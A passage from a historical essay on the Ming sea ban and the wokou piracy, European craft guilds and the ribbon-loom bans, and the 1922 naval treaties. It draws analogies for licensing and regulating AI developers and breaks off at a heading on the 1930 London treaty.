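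Provincial governments wanted a share of the money. In 1509 officials at Guangzhou got permission to lift some restrictions and charge a 20% duty on incoming cargo to help pay for defence. Zurndorfer reports that within a few years other officials objected that imports such as pepper and tortoiseshell were not everyday necessities, and that foreigners were working with local criminals to buy or kidnap children. Unlicensed traders were also meeting ships offshore, where nobody paid duty. Nakajima describes a similar mixture in these years of smuggling from Zhangzhou Bay, in Fujian province, and more open trade in the Pearl River estuary, near Guangzhou, with ships that had no connection to tribute.

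Then legal trade with Japan closed just as it was becoming more valuable. In 1523 two rival Japanese missions fought each other at Ningbo, and by the middle of the century the court was refusing Japanese missions altogether. Japan had opened rich silver mines in the 1530s and 1540s, and China needed silver as currency because its paper money had collapsed and its economy was growing. Chinese silk could sell in Japan for ten times its original price. Merchants met secretly on Shuangyu, an island near Ningbo, to exchange silk for silver, and Portuguese traders brought weapons.

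Breaking the ban had become much more profitable, and the risk of punishment was still low. The court had banned two-masted ships in 1525, but the rule could work only if coastal officials were willing to enforce it.

### The crackdown and the raids

*The Golden Age of the Wakō*, a student project drawing on research by the economists James Kai-sing Kung and Chicheng Ma, says that merchants could trade before 1550 as long as they cooperated with the coastal patrols. Then the court began to enforce the ban. Catalyst's *What Can We Learn From 16th Century Pirates?*, an opinion piece by Art Carden in favour of free trade, reports that the crackdown destroyed about 1,200 boats and killed hundreds of smugglers and traders. The authorities put households into groups of ten that had to watch one another, and if anyone broke the ban, officials were to execute everyone in the group. In 1551 the court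 also banned fishing boats.

According to Carden, pirate attacks rose from about one a year before the crackdown to about thirty a year during it. *The Golden Age of the Wakō* counts more than 500 raids in seventeen years, almost 120 of them in 1555-56. Some raids involved several thousand pirates.

Chinese writers called the raiders *wokou*, or "Japanese pirates", but roughly 80% were Chinese. Others came from Japan, Siam, Malacca and Portugal. Xu Jie, a senior minister, wrote in 1552 that poor people became thieves and then found that they "ride tigers that they can't dismount". Several of the pirate leaders had been merchants. One of them, Wang Zhi, worked in his family's salt business, traded abroad while enforcement was weak, and turned to piracy when the crackdown ruined him. He was rumoured to have 100,000 followers before the Ming executed him in 1559.

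A rough calculation shows how stricter enforcement could turn smugglers into raiders. Suppose that farming brings in 1 unit a year, smuggling 5 and raiding 4, and that getting caught costs the equivalent of 20. If patrols catch 5% of smugglers and 10% of raiders each year, then

smuggling is worth 5 − (0.05 × 20) = 4, and raiding is worth 4 − (0.10 × 20) = 2.

At first, people smuggle. Suppose patrols then start to catch 30% of smugglers, while raiders, who travel in large armed bands, still face a 10% risk of capture. Smuggling falls in value to −1, while raiding is still worth 2 and farming 1, so the smugglers become raiders.

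The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the court's problem. Smuggling already carried the death penalty, so the court could hardly deter raiders with a harsher one. It could make raiding more dangerous, which in this example means catching more than 15% of raiders a year and in practice meant sending an army. Or it could offer people a legal living that paid better than raiding.

### Kung and Ma's test

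Kung and Ma (2014), in *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China*, tested whether the crackdown caused the raids. Much else was changing at the time, so the rise in piracy after 1550 could have had other causes. They therefore compared coastal prefectures (administrative districts). If the ban drove people to piracy by cutting them off from trade, attacks should have risen most where there had been the most trade.

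Smugglers did not report their business to the government, so Kung and Ma needed a substitute for trade figures. They used each prefecture's suitability for making silk, one of China's main exports. This measure has an advantage over silk production because pirate raids could reduce production but could not change soil or climate. Their citations include the Ming court's official records, Chinese studies of the pirates, and modern United Nations data on soils and growing conditions.

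In outline, the test compares two changes:

(attacks during the crackdown − attacks before it) in the more suitable prefectures, and

(attacks during the crackdown − attacks before it) in the less suitable ones.

Kung and Ma found that the rise in attacks was 1.3 times greater in the prefectures more suitable for silk. Looking at changes removes the effect of permanent differences, such as one prefecture having more hidden coves than another, and comparing the two groups removes the effect of anything that raised piracy equally along the whole coast.

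This fits the explanation that merchants turned pirate, but it also fits a simpler one, that pirates went where the plunder was best. Silk districts had more silk to steal and Japanese buyers had more silver to pay for it, so raiders who had never been traders might have chosen the same targets in the 1550s. The main silk centres were also around the middle of China's coast, which was easier to reach from Japan than the far south, so any increase in raiding from Japan could have hit them hardest.

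The 1550 crackdown may have been partly a response to trouble that it then made worse. Smuggling and violence had already been growing along the coast, and some historians date the great wave of piracy from 1548. Stricter enforcement may also have led officials to record attacks they would once have ignored. The comparison shows where piracy rose most, but not how many of the 500 or so raids would have happened without the crackdown.

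Other historians give the ban a large share of the blame, but not all of it. Murakami (2017), in *The rise and fall of the Chinese pirates*, names the ban and a shortage of money in circulation as the main factors. Robert Antony, who studies Chinese piracy, puts more weight on the strains of a boom that left many poor seafarers without access to legitimate trade, but he also thinks the bans encouraged crime and turned much of the coastal population into criminals. Kung and Ma's result and the careers of men like Wang Zhi make it likely that the crackdown was a major cause of the raids.

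### The opening of Yuegang

In 1567, when a new emperor came to the throne, the court began allowing Chinese merchants with permits to sail abroad from Yuegang ("Moon Harbour"), a well-known smuggling port in Fujian. It renamed the port Haicheng, or "clear seas". Trade with Japan remained illegal, and foreigners still could not land in China except on tribute missions. The government also limited the number of permits, with sixteen a year for Luzon in the Philippines, the most popular destination.

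*The Golden Age of the Wakō* reports that attacks soon fell below twenty a year and that many pirates returned to trade. The permits don't deserve all the credit, because the raids had peaked in the mid-1550s and Ming commanders had won their main campaigns against the pirates by 1567. In *From Haijin to Kaihai*, Lim finds that the court moved towards an open policy in stages and relaxed the ban only once it had a workable way to keep the coast secure and collect customs revenue. Lim therefore rejects the common view that the court gave in to pressure from the coast.

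If Lim is right, the permits probably did more to keep piracy low than to reduce it in the first place. Some pirates carried on regardless, including Lin Feng, who raided several towns in the 1570s. Imperial forces had to hunt him down, capturing nearly 2,000 of his crew.

Many merchants evaded the permit system. Spanish records show many more Chinese ships at Manila than the permits allowed, and scores of others sailed to Nagasaki, for which the government issued no permits. This illegal trade did not bring back raids on the scale of the 1550s, presumably because merchants who could make a good living from trade did not need to attack anyone. The court nevertheless banned foreign trade again in 1626.

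The original ban was law for 196 years but was effective for much less of that time. It seems to have limited trade fairly well for about the first sixty years, when the state was strong and the Ryukyu outlet was working, and it certainly changed people's behaviour from 1550 to 1567. Between those periods, it mainly determined who could trade openly and who had to pay for protection.

### Who gained and who paid

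The court was the first to benefit from the ban, which let it buy foreign goods at prices it set and sell Chinese goods without competition from its own subjects. The Ryukyu kingdom also did well as a middleman until the Ming government tired of paying for Ryukyu's missions.

As enforcement weakened, more of the profit went to smugglers and the people who protected them. Pirate groups sought shelter with influential families and local administrators, who then had reason to keep their dealings quiet. Officials from the southeastern coast had considerable influence at court and may have been behind the restrictions of 1525 and 1551, since legal trade would have brought the state's tax collectors into their home districts. Quarrels over who would control the revenue also defeated early attempts to raise Yuegang's administrative status. Ng argues more generally in *Boundaries and Beyond* that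 such boundaries protected the wealthy and powerful, who often drew them.

Foreigners also benefited from the ban. The Portuguese bribed an official at Guangzhou, helped the authorities drive off pirates, and in 1557 gained the right to live in Macao. From there they carried Chinese silk to Japan and brought back silver, a trade that Chinese merchants could not legally enter even after 1567.

Coastal communities suffered as a result. Merchants and fishermen lost their boats, and families risked execution for a neighbour's offence. Raiders looted houses and tombs and sold captives as slaves. Zurndorfer argues that the authorities were willing to ignore the trade in people while they profited from the commerce around it.

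### Did the ban cost China its technological lead?

*Connection to the history of Late Imperial China* (2005), a page from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, says that most current historians question the popular belief that China turned away from the sea after Zheng He, stagnated, and so fell behind Europe. It says that John Fairbank and Joseph Needham popularised this belief in the 1950s. *Isolation, Neglect, and Decay* (2019), an article in a student journal, defends a milder version, arguing that the Ming cared much more about the northern steppe than about the coast, and that this neglect of the coast had serious consequences for China's future at sea.

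Siu suggests that the stronger version appeals to people because it gives one simple answer to why East Asia did not modernise when the West did.

The evidence for it is poor. CCTV notes that Chinese ships continued to dominate commerce in Southeast Asia until the nineteenth century. Sailors also remembered the routes to the west. The historian Timothy Brook points to a Chinese navigator's guide, probably based on a book printed in 1537, that gives compass bearings as far as the mouth of the Persian Gulf. The Ming government also kept many naval vessels for coastal defence long after Zheng He. The dates do not fit well, because the ban ended in 1567, some two centuries before Europe began to industrialise.

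The ban may have done narrower damage by holding back Chinese shipbuilding. The state gave up its largest ships, and the rules on masts gave private builders a reason to keep theirs small. But the dynasty's most dangerous enemies were the Mongols, who attacked by land, so it had little military need for an ocean-going fleet, much as the Tokugawa shoguns had little need for newer guns.

### The Qing coastal clearance

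The Qing dynasty, which succeeded the Ming, imposed a harsher policy. From 1661 to 1683 it forbade people to live or work on the coast, to weaken Ming loyalists who had bases in Taiwan. The clearance devastated coastal communities, but it had a definite purpose, and the Kangxi emperor lifted the prohibition on sea trade in 1684, soon after the Qing captured Taiwan.

Hongwu's ban had no comparable end point. It was meant to stop pirates, contain old enemies, keep silver in China and strengthen the court, so no single event could show that it had succeeded. By the time most of the original reasons had faded, powerful people had found new reasons to keep it.

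### What the case suggests for AI

A government that bans a profitable activity outright gives everyone who depends on it a reason to resist. AI developers facing such a ban could move abroad, hide their work or win over the officials who are supposed to watch them, and their customers and investors might help. A licensing system that left most commercial uses of AI legal would give fewer people a reason to do any of this, and regulators could see who was doing what.

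The Ming ban also suggests that penalties should rise with the danger. If training a modest model without a licence carried the same punishment as building a system designed for cyberattacks, a developer who had already done the first would have little to lose by doing the second.

Partial legalisation still requires enforcement. On Lim's account, the court opened Yuegang only when it could police the coast and collect the duties. An AI regulator that issued licences but could not inspect anyone would gain little beyond paperwork. It would also help to state at the start what would end a restriction, as the fall of Taiwan ended the Qing clearance, so that people who profit from the restriction find it harder to prolong.

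Silk, however, was harmless, so the court lost little by letting people sell it. If the danger lies in an AI capability itself, each licence to develop it allows some of the danger the regulator is trying to prevent. The Ming could also tolerate scores of unlicensed ships at Manila and Nagasaki, but an AI regulator could not tolerate similar evasion if a single unlicensed system could cause catastrophic harm.

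## European craft guilds and their limits on entry and new machines

A craft guild was an association of master craftsmen in one trade, usually in one town, whose members alone could legally practise that trade there. Guilds spread through Europe from around 1100 and kept their powers in much of the continent until the late eighteenth century, and in some countries until the 1860s. Guild masters wrote most of their own restrictions, unlike the Tokugawa and Ming rulers, who imposed theirs on other people. The masters limited competition among themselves, kept outsiders from competing, and paid governments to help.

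Masters said the rules protected skill and quality. Economic historians still disagree about how far that was true and whether anyone except the masters and their rulers gained.

### How a guild restrained competition

Anyone who wanted to practise a guild's trade had to join the guild, and joining was hard. *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie, 2014) describes the usual route. A boy served for years as an apprentice, with little or no pay. In many guilds he then had to work for other masters as a journeyman, or day labourer, usually at capped wages. Finally, he might have to make a "masterpiece" for the existing masters to judge, and they would lose some customers to each new master.

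The average fee to enter a guild came to more than a year's income, according to Ogilvie in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds*, and the grocers of sixteenth-century Paris charged a journeyman about nine years' wages. Some guilds fixed the number of masters. Seventeenth-century Paris, with half a million inhabitants, allowed 72 clockmakers. Nearly all guilds excluded women, apart from masters' widows, and nearly all excluded Jews.

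Guilds also limited how much business a master could take from his neighbours. Many allowed him one workshop, a set number of apprentices and journeymen, and a maximum output, and some weavers' guilds limited his looms too. Guilds fixed prices and often prescribed materials and methods in detail, partly because this made unlicensed work easier to spot. A fourteenth-century Catalan writer explained the fear of new tools by arguing that 100 or 200 shoemakers would be ruined if one could make 70 shoes a day while others made 20. At those rates one man would displace only two or three others, but the writer presumably expected the new tools to spread.

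Governments enforced guild rules. In 1669 a German town court fined the weaver Hannss Schrotter a maidservant's average annual wage for employing a female servant to weave. In 1662 a court in Bohemia fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild. In return, guilds gave rulers cash, loans and help collecting taxes. One German weavers' guild spent the equivalent of 115 days of a master's earnings on lobbying and outside disputes every year from 1598 to 1760.

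Evasion was common, as it was under the Ming sea ban. In 1706, illegal wigmakers in Paris bribed guild officials with the equivalent of one or two years of a journeyman's wages. Some historians conclude from such cases that guild privileges had little effect. Ogilvie replies that nobody pays a large bribe to escape a rule that doesn't constrain them, and that illegal producers faced higher costs and risks even when they stayed in business. She seems right, although a bribe shows only that a rule mattered to the person who paid it.

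### The ban on the ribbon loom

A traditional ribbon weaver made one ribbon at a time. The ribbon loom, also called the engine loom or multi-shuttle frame, let one worker weave several side by side. It threatened guild ribbon-makers in the way the Catalan writer had feared, and they asked their governments to ban it.

In the best-known and least reliable story about the loom, an inventor in Danzig (now Gdańsk) built a machine around 1580 that wove four to six pieces at once, and the city authorities had him secretly strangled or drowned because they feared it would make weavers destitute. The Italian writer Secondo Lancellotti published this in the 1630s, about half a century after the supposed killing, on the word of a man who said he had seen the machine. Karl Marx made the story famous by repeating it in *Capital*. A secret murder might leave no records, so nobody can rule it out, but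 a secondhand report published so long afterward is weak evidence. Apart from this story, little is known about the loom's history in the sixteenth century.

The evidence for the bans themselves is stronger, though the dates of the local ones call for some caution because the usual list goes back to compilations of the late eighteenth century. The broadest ban covered the whole Holy Roman Empire and is usually dated to 1685. The emperor renewed it in 1719, which suggests that people had been ignoring it. Foreigners who used the loom could still undersell the guild masters. Ogilvie reports that most European governments therefore also blocked imports of cheap ribbons from the Netherlands and Basel, where weavers used it.

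Refugees from the Netherlands and France started Basel's silk-ribbon industry early in the seventeenth century. According to the Historisches Museum Basel, the city's weavers gained an advantage over their French competitors only around 1670, when they reconstructed a Dutch loom. Cottage weavers in the surrounding countryside operated the machines, so merchants could combine the city's trade connections with labour outside its craft guilds.

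In a chapter on the loom in *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (edited by Epstein and Prak, 2008), the historian Ulrich Pfister contrasts the decline of the guild weavers at Augsburg with the rise of Basel. But he concludes that guilds passed on skills that helped the new loom spread, even where individual members resisted it. Some masters could also find profitable alternatives to adopting it. Pfister thinks this helps explain why guilds multiplied while manufacturing grew.

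The restrictions probably protected guild ribbon-makers in their home markets for a time. But they also raised ribbon prices there, and they could not stop anyone in Basel or the Netherlands from using the loom.

### Epstein's defence and Ogilvie's evidence

In the most influential modern defence of guilds, *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998), the economic historian S. R. Epstein argued that guilds arose to provide training in skills that workers could take from one employer to another. A master lost money on a new apprentice at first, through spoiled materials and wasted time, and recovered it later, when the apprentice worked well for little pay. If the apprentice could leave for a rival workshop as soon as he became useful, the master had little reason to teach him properly. A guild could solve this by forbidding its members to hire runaway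 apprentices.

Epstein also argued that journeymen carried techniques from region to region as they looked for work, and that the guild's monopoly gave inventors a temporary reward. The guilds' main competitor was rural putting-out, in which merchants supplied materials to country households and collected the finished goods. Epstein thought this system used more new technology than it created. The Basel ribbon trade fits that description fairly well, since its cottage weavers worked on a copied design.

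The evidence on this side comes mostly from studies of particular trades. Epstein and Prak's edited collection has eleven chapters, on subjects including Lyon silk, clockmaking and the London guilds. Francesca Trivellato's chapter is about silk and glass in Venice, which historians had long treated as the standard example of guilds causing decline. She finds that the city's guild trades changed a great deal. Silk producers moved into lighter and cheaper fabrics. The glassblowers' guild had 162 masters in 1674 and more than 250 a century later, though many of those were out of work. She argues that a guild's response to an invention often depended on things outside its control, such as government protection and foreign competition.

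Trivellato's findings show that guilds did not always freeze technology. They are weaker evidence that guilds helped, because Venetian glassmakers might have done as well or better without a guild.

For her book *The European Guilds* (2019), Sheilagh Ogilvie, an economic historian then at Cambridge, collected 17,384 observations of guild behaviour from 1,032 sources, covering 23 modern countries and about nine centuries. She wanted a large collection because almost any theory of guilds fits at least one guild. According to the page where she published the data, 12,051 of the observations are qualitative, such as a guild forbidding a device or paying a ruler for a privilege. The other 5,333 are numerical, such as the share of new masters who were masters' sons.

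Her findings on training weaken Epstein's argument. Between a third and a half of guild apprentices dropped out, and 60% of Italian guilds had no training requirements. In the ribbon-makers' guild at Rouen, in Normandy, over half the masters were masters' sons who had never been apprentices, and another third had entered through special "privileges", which outsiders could buy. Fewer than a tenth had come through a guild apprenticeship. In industries such as Yorkshire worsted (a smooth woollen cloth), people learned the work without a guild.

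Epstein and Ogilvie also argued over whether a group of worsted weavers' guilds in southwestern Germany rationed entry. The guilds had imposed quotas in 1611 and tightened them later. *The Trouble with Guilds*, a forum post summarising the exchange, says that Epstein at first denied the rationing, arguing that a master could take as many apprentices as he liked.

Ogilvie's database is large but not conclusive. In *The European Guilds*, a review of Ogilvie's book, de Vries (2019) points out that the evidence mixes events with written rules and the claims of interested parties, and doubts that anyone can safely draw a verdict from this mixture. Nearly half the observations come from the Low Countries and German-speaking Europe. Only 706 concern innovation, compared with 4,919 on barriers to entry. The database probably also overrepresents conflict over new machines, because quarrels left petitions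 and court records, while quiet adoption by a guild may have left none.

De Vries is least persuaded by the link between weak guilds and economic growth. Ogilvie finds that Britain and the Low Countries had the weakest guilds and the strongest economies, but those places differed from the rest of Europe in many other ways. De Vries also asks whether guilds were any worse than the special interests that every society has. Ogilvie accepts that the association doesn't prove guilds caused slow growth, and she names war, high taxes and powerful landlords among the other possible causes.

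Some of her best evidence comes from smaller cases in which a trade changed soon after its guild lost power. When some Dutch town governments made guilds lower their entry barriers in the 1750s, many poorer people, especially women, joined the trades. The woollen industry of Brno, in the Czech lands, began to grow quickly in the 1760s after the weavers' guilds lost control over entry and technology. These cases are hard to explain if guild barriers only kept out people who lacked the skill. They don't prove that every guild was harmful, though, and a government may have acted when a trade was about to grow anyway.

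Epstein was probably right that guilds trained some people well and that some guilds accepted new techniques, but Ogilvie is more convincing on the larger question of whom guilds served. Masters gained the most, and rulers took a share. Customers lost, as did journeymen whose wages the masters held down and people who could have done the work but never got the chance. Even a master's widow could usually keep the workshop only on restrictive terms. Widows headed 18% of town households but only 8% of guild workshops.

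### Did inspection protect quality?

The guilds' most respectable justification for their rules was that they protected quality. A buyer often knows less about a product than its maker does, so sellers of bad goods can undercut sellers of good ones. An inspector who put a seal only on sound cloth would help both honest weavers and their customers.

Guild inspectors often did their job badly. They examined the work of fellow members, whom they had little reason to offend. A German inspector complained in 1660 that the sealing of cloth went "very badly" and that anyone who said so made enemies. Fines for poor work were usually too small to deter it. Inspectors tended to check obvious features such as size, which merchants could check themselves, and were weakest on the hidden faults that buyers most needed help finding. Wholesale merchants often inspected the goods again before buying them.

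Some inspectors also rejected goods that customers wanted. In 1661 a German guild refused to seal the cloth of one of its members, Jacob Zeyher, complaining that it was terrible and that his low prices hurt the guild. Zeyher answered that people in Offenburg wanted it like that. A buyer who knows that cloth is coarse and prefers to pay less has not been cheated.

Some industries succeeded without guild inspection. Hondschoote, a rural textile district in Flanders, sold cloth all over Europe from the fourteenth to the sixteenth century and outcompeted the guilds of the Flemish towns. Yorkshire's worsted makers succeeded in the eighteenth century with cloth that contemporaries called "cheap and nasty". Unguilded producers could also do fine work. The women who made Venetian lace, for example, had a high reputation. Several industries relied on inspections by merchants, towns or states instead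 of guilds.

Marginal Revolution's *The European Guilds* (2019), a blog post about Ogilvie's book, quotes her conclusion that guild ordinances paid too little attention to quality for it to have been a major concern. This is suggestive, but a short rule can still be important. The comparison with unguilded cloth is stronger evidence, at least for goods that a merchant could judge by sight and touch. It is weaker evidence for medicines or gold, whose faults an ordinary buyer might not discover until too late. Even for those goods, the inspectors would have needed some independence from the people they inspected.

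### Why guilds lasted

Ogilvie explains the guilds' long life by the way they distributed gains and losses. The small German town of Fulda had 8,500 inhabitants in 1784, and its guilds averaged 13 members each. Suppose that one of these guilds cost every inhabitant one coin a year in higher prices, and that half of the money was wasted or went to the ruler. Each master would still gain

(8,500 × 1 × 0.5) / 13 ≈ 327 coins a year.

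No inhabitant would spend much time fighting over one coin, while the 13 masters would fight hard for 327 each. The guild could therefore survive indefinitely even though the town lost twice as much as the masters gained. The figures are invented, but the French finance minister Turgot described the same problem when he tried unsuccessfully to abolish the guilds in 1776. He warned the king that many people profited from them, including some at the palace who made money from the guilds' endless disputes.

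Epstein thought that guilds lasted more than five hundred years because they were useful, and he pointed out that they disappeared because states abolished them by decree, not because they had failed to adapt. This fits France better than England. Only a quarter of the English guilds that existed in 1500 survived to 1600, and by 1650 guilds were in decay even in many of the old chartered towns. Abolition by decree is also weak evidence that guilds were still useful, since a guild that depended on the state to enforce its monopoly could outlive its usefulness until the state stopped.

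### Rural industry and rival states

After about 1500 much industry moved to the countryside, where town guilds had trouble enforcing their rules. This badly weakened the guilds in England and the Low Countries. Elsewhere the guilds persuaded governments to restrict rural competitors, and in parts of central and southern Europe rural craftsmen formed their own guilds. By 1782, 85% of cotton manufacturing in Normandy took place in small enclaves outside guild control.

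The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues more broadly that competition between states made new technology harder to block in Europe. The people a new technology harms will use politics to stop it if they can. In a large empire, they need to win over only one government. Europe had many, so an inventor whom one ruler turned away could try another. A ruler who protected old trades for too long also risked falling behind his neighbours in wealth and military power.

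This argument depends on how independently states make their decisions. Suppose that each of 20 states has a 90% chance of banning a machine. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them ban it is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so at least one state will very probably allow it. If the other 19 copy the first, the chance that all of them ban it rises to 90%.

European states sometimes copied one another, as their restrictions on ribbons show, but the Netherlands and Basel stayed outside the ban, which was enough to keep the loom in use. Similarly, entrepreneurs in the Rhineland were among the first in German-speaking Europe to adopt English textile machinery because they could get round guild opposition with a factory permit from a neighbouring state. Epstein (2006) also stressed movement between regions, arguing that guilds could not have held technical change close to zero before 1800,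 since technological leadership kept passing from one part of Europe to another.

The German lands were divided among many governments yet had some of Europe's strongest guilds, so fragmentation alone was not enough to defeat them. Territories such as Württemberg kept blocking new techniques well into the nineteenth century. Competition between governments seems to have weakened guilds most where a business could move easily and the neighbouring government had no guilds to please. Ogilvie also attributes the guilds' decline to parliaments that limited the sale of privileges and governments that found better ways to tax and borrow.

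In much of continental Europe, guilds ended only through political force. Revolutionary France abolished its guilds in 1791, and tens of thousands of people applied for permission to work in trades that the guilds had controlled. French armies then abolished guilds in the Low Countries and parts of Italy and Germany. Austria, Spain, the Scandinavian countries and some German states kept theirs until the 1860s or later.

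Guilds therefore legally existed for roughly seven centuries in some places, but how long they had real power varied much more. In England they had largely lost it by the mid-seventeenth century, while in Württemberg they kept it into the nineteenth. Guilds could delay a particular machine in a particular town for generations, but they never stopped technical progress in Europe as a whole.

### Licensing AI developers

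Guild history is a warning about safety rules that the leading AI companies help to write. A licence to train powerful models could require expensive tests and a large compliance staff. Those requirements might reduce real dangers, but they would also keep out smaller competitors. The established companies would therefore have a reason to defend the rules whether or not the rules made anyone safer. As with the guild rules in Fulda, the survival of such a system for fifty years would not prove that it worked.

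Better evidence would come from comparisons like those at Brno and Hondschoote. A regulator could check whether licensed developers have fewer serious accidents than similar unlicensed ones, or whether dropping a particular test makes any difference. People with no stake in the answer should make these comparisons. Inspectors who approve AI systems should not depend on the companies for their pay or their next job, or they will face the same pressure as the cloth inspector of 1660. A rule that sets a required result, such as a limit on how often a model may assist with dangerous requests, leaves developers more room to find better methods than a rule that prescribes how to train the model.

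The comparison with cloth has a limit. The people of Offenburg could choose Zeyher's bad cloth because they would wear it themselves. If an AI system helps someone carry out a cyberattack, the victims may never have chosen to use it, so telling customers about its quality does not protect them. A compulsory pass-or-fail test is therefore easier to justify for such a system than it was for cloth.

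The competition that Mokyr describes would undermine good AI rules as well as bad ones. Developers could move abroad, as the Rhineland manufacturers did, to escape either a pointless fee or a necessary safety test. An agreement among states could prevent such moves, but if the shared rule turned out to be a mistake, no place like Basel would remain outside it to show that.

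## The Washington and London naval treaties, 1922-1936

From 1922 to 1936 the five strongest naval powers (the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy) limited one another's battleships by treaty. Unlike guild masters, they had no government above them to enforce the rules, but the three leading navies kept to the limit on battleship numbers until the treaties expired. They also put money and talent into cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers. In Japan, a group of admirals came to see the treaties as an insult and worked to end them.

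### Why three navies wanted relief

After the First World War, admirals still measured a fleet by its capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers. Battlecruisers carried guns similar to those of battleships but usually had less armour, which made them faster. The war had eliminated the German, Austrian and Russian fleets as competitors, but the winners kept building. According to an overview by the historian Roger Dingman for the U.S. Naval Institute, Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history, the Japanese parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Britain had built the huge battlecruiser *Hood*.

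These programmes were very expensive. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning 1994) reports that the navy took the largest share of Japan's postwar budget and that naval spending rose from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921. The United States could afford a race, but Japan could not, and Britain had just paid for four years of war. Some people also doubted that battleships were still worth the money. German submarines had devastated British merchant shipping, while battleships had fought no decisive battle. The American airman Billy Mitchell insisted that bombers could sink battleships.

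Each government had other reasons to negotiate. President Warren Harding faced pressure from Congress and wanted a success that would unite his party. He planned to talk sweetly to the other powers at first and, if they refused, to tell them, "God damn you, it's a race!" Britain's alliance with Japan, which the Americans disliked, was due for renewal. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, reasoned that if Japan accepted a smaller navy, the Americans would have to shrink theirs too and would be less of a threat in the Pacific.

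### The 1922 bargain

When the conference opened in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates by naming the ships he wanted each country to scrap. The General Board, the US Navy's senior advisers, had wanted 820,000 tons of capital ships. Hughes proposed that all the countries stop building immediately, which would leave the three main fleets in a ratio of about 5:5:3. The Board protested in vain, according to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, a lecture on the Board's part in naval arms limitation.

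The text of the resulting Five-Power Treaty, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set these limits on total tonnage:

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

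The capital-ship limits work out at 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. Some accounts give the last two figures as 1.75, but 175,000 is exactly a third of 525,000.

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a bore over 16 inches. The powers also agreed to a ten-year building holiday from November 1921, during which they would start no new capital ships except two British ones and a few French and Italian ones. After the holiday, a country could replace a ship only when it was twenty years old.

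The treaty also specified how ships were to be scrapped. Within six months of the treaty coming into force, the owner had to strip each condemned ship of its guns, ammunition and range-finders, and of either its side armour or its engines. Within eighteen months, the owner had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target. The United States had to scrap 28 capital ships, built or still under construction, according to the encyclopedia entry *Five-Power Naval Treaty*. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* gives 30 for Britain and 13 for Japan, and notes that many of the scrapped ships were obsolete. Arms Control Wonk (2012) puts the total given up at 771,000 tons for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan, which together equals about fifty battleships of the maximum size.

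Japan's naval planners had wanted a fleet 70% as large as America's and got 60%. Both countries expected any war between them to end in a great battle in the western Pacific, after the American fleet had crossed the ocean. If the Americans set out with 100 ships, a Japanese fleet of 70 would need to sink 30 of them during the crossing to fight that battle on equal terms, while a fleet of 60 would need to sink 40.

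Katō Tomosaburō accepted 60% in return for a freeze on bases. The United States promised not to build new fortifications or enlarge its naval bases in the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutian Islands, though Hawaii was exempt. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong, and Japan accepted it for Formosa (now Taiwan) and several island groups. Without a well-equipped base near Japan, the American fleet would arrive there in worse condition, which partly compensated for the ships Japan had given up. Japan also kept its new battleship *Mutsu*, which the Americans had wanted to scrap.

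Hughes had an advantage in these talks because American codebreakers were reading Japan's cables and could confirm what it would take to get Japan to agree on the ratio.

### Cruisers, carriers and submarines

The delegates failed to limit how many smaller warships each country could build. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain refused to limit cruisers and destroyers because it relied on them to fight submarines. Hughes settled for limits on the size of each ship and its guns. Apart from capital ships and carriers, no warship could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but a country could build as many of these ships as it liked.

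Before the war, cruisers normally displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, and British and American ones usually carried six-inch guns. After 1922 the leading navies built large numbers of "treaty cruisers", which had eight-inch guns and displaced at or near 10,000 tons. *Treaty Cruiser*, a reference page on the type, says that the treaty limit became a minimum as well as a maximum. Navies that expected to face 10,000-ton cruisers had little use for 7,000-ton ones. Japan announced a large programme of cruisers, destroyers and submarines in 1922, and the other navies soon followed.

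The treaty was only one reason for the bigger cruisers. American officers had admired Britain's wartime *Hawkins* design, which displaced 9,750 tons, and the General Board was recommending 10,000-ton cruisers before the conference met. They wanted ships that could cover the long distances between American bases in the Pacific. Fanning explains that the Board wanted a range of 10,000 miles, a speed of 35 knots and guns that fired 250-pound shells instead of 100-pound ones. To fit all of that within the treaty's 10,000-ton limit, the designers had to save weight on armour.

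Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* says that France and Japan in particular used the lack of limits to make up for their smaller battle fleets. Many submarines built in these years had a long range and high surface speed, which suited Japan's plan to weaken an American fleet as it crossed the Pacific.

To save money, each country could convert two of its condemned capital ships into aircraft carriers, then a new kind of weapon. The treaty allowed these conversions to reach 33,000 tons, while other carriers could not exceed 27,000. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Japan also planned to convert two battlecruisers, but an earthquake wrecked one in 1923, so Japan used a battleship hull instead. The two ships became the *Akagi* and *Kaga*. France converted an unfinished battleship.

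The treaty did cap carriers, but its negotiators knew little about what carriers could do. They classed every existing carrier as experimental and let its owner replace it at any age. They also counted only carriers of more than 10,000 tons, so a navy could build smaller ones without using its allowance. In December 1941, the *Akagi* and *Kaga* were among the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor.

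Fanning goes too far in calling the building holiday a sham because of these conversions, as does Arms Control Wonk in calling it a fiction because the competition moved to cruisers and submarines. The holiday applied to capital ships, and of the three leading navies, only Britain started any during those years, building the two that the treaty allowed. The race was also much smaller than before. The London treaty of 1930 eventually allowed the three navies 435,200 tons of heavy cruisers between them, about as much as twelve of the largest permitted battleships, whereas they had given up four times that tonnage in capital ships.

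### The London treaty of 1930

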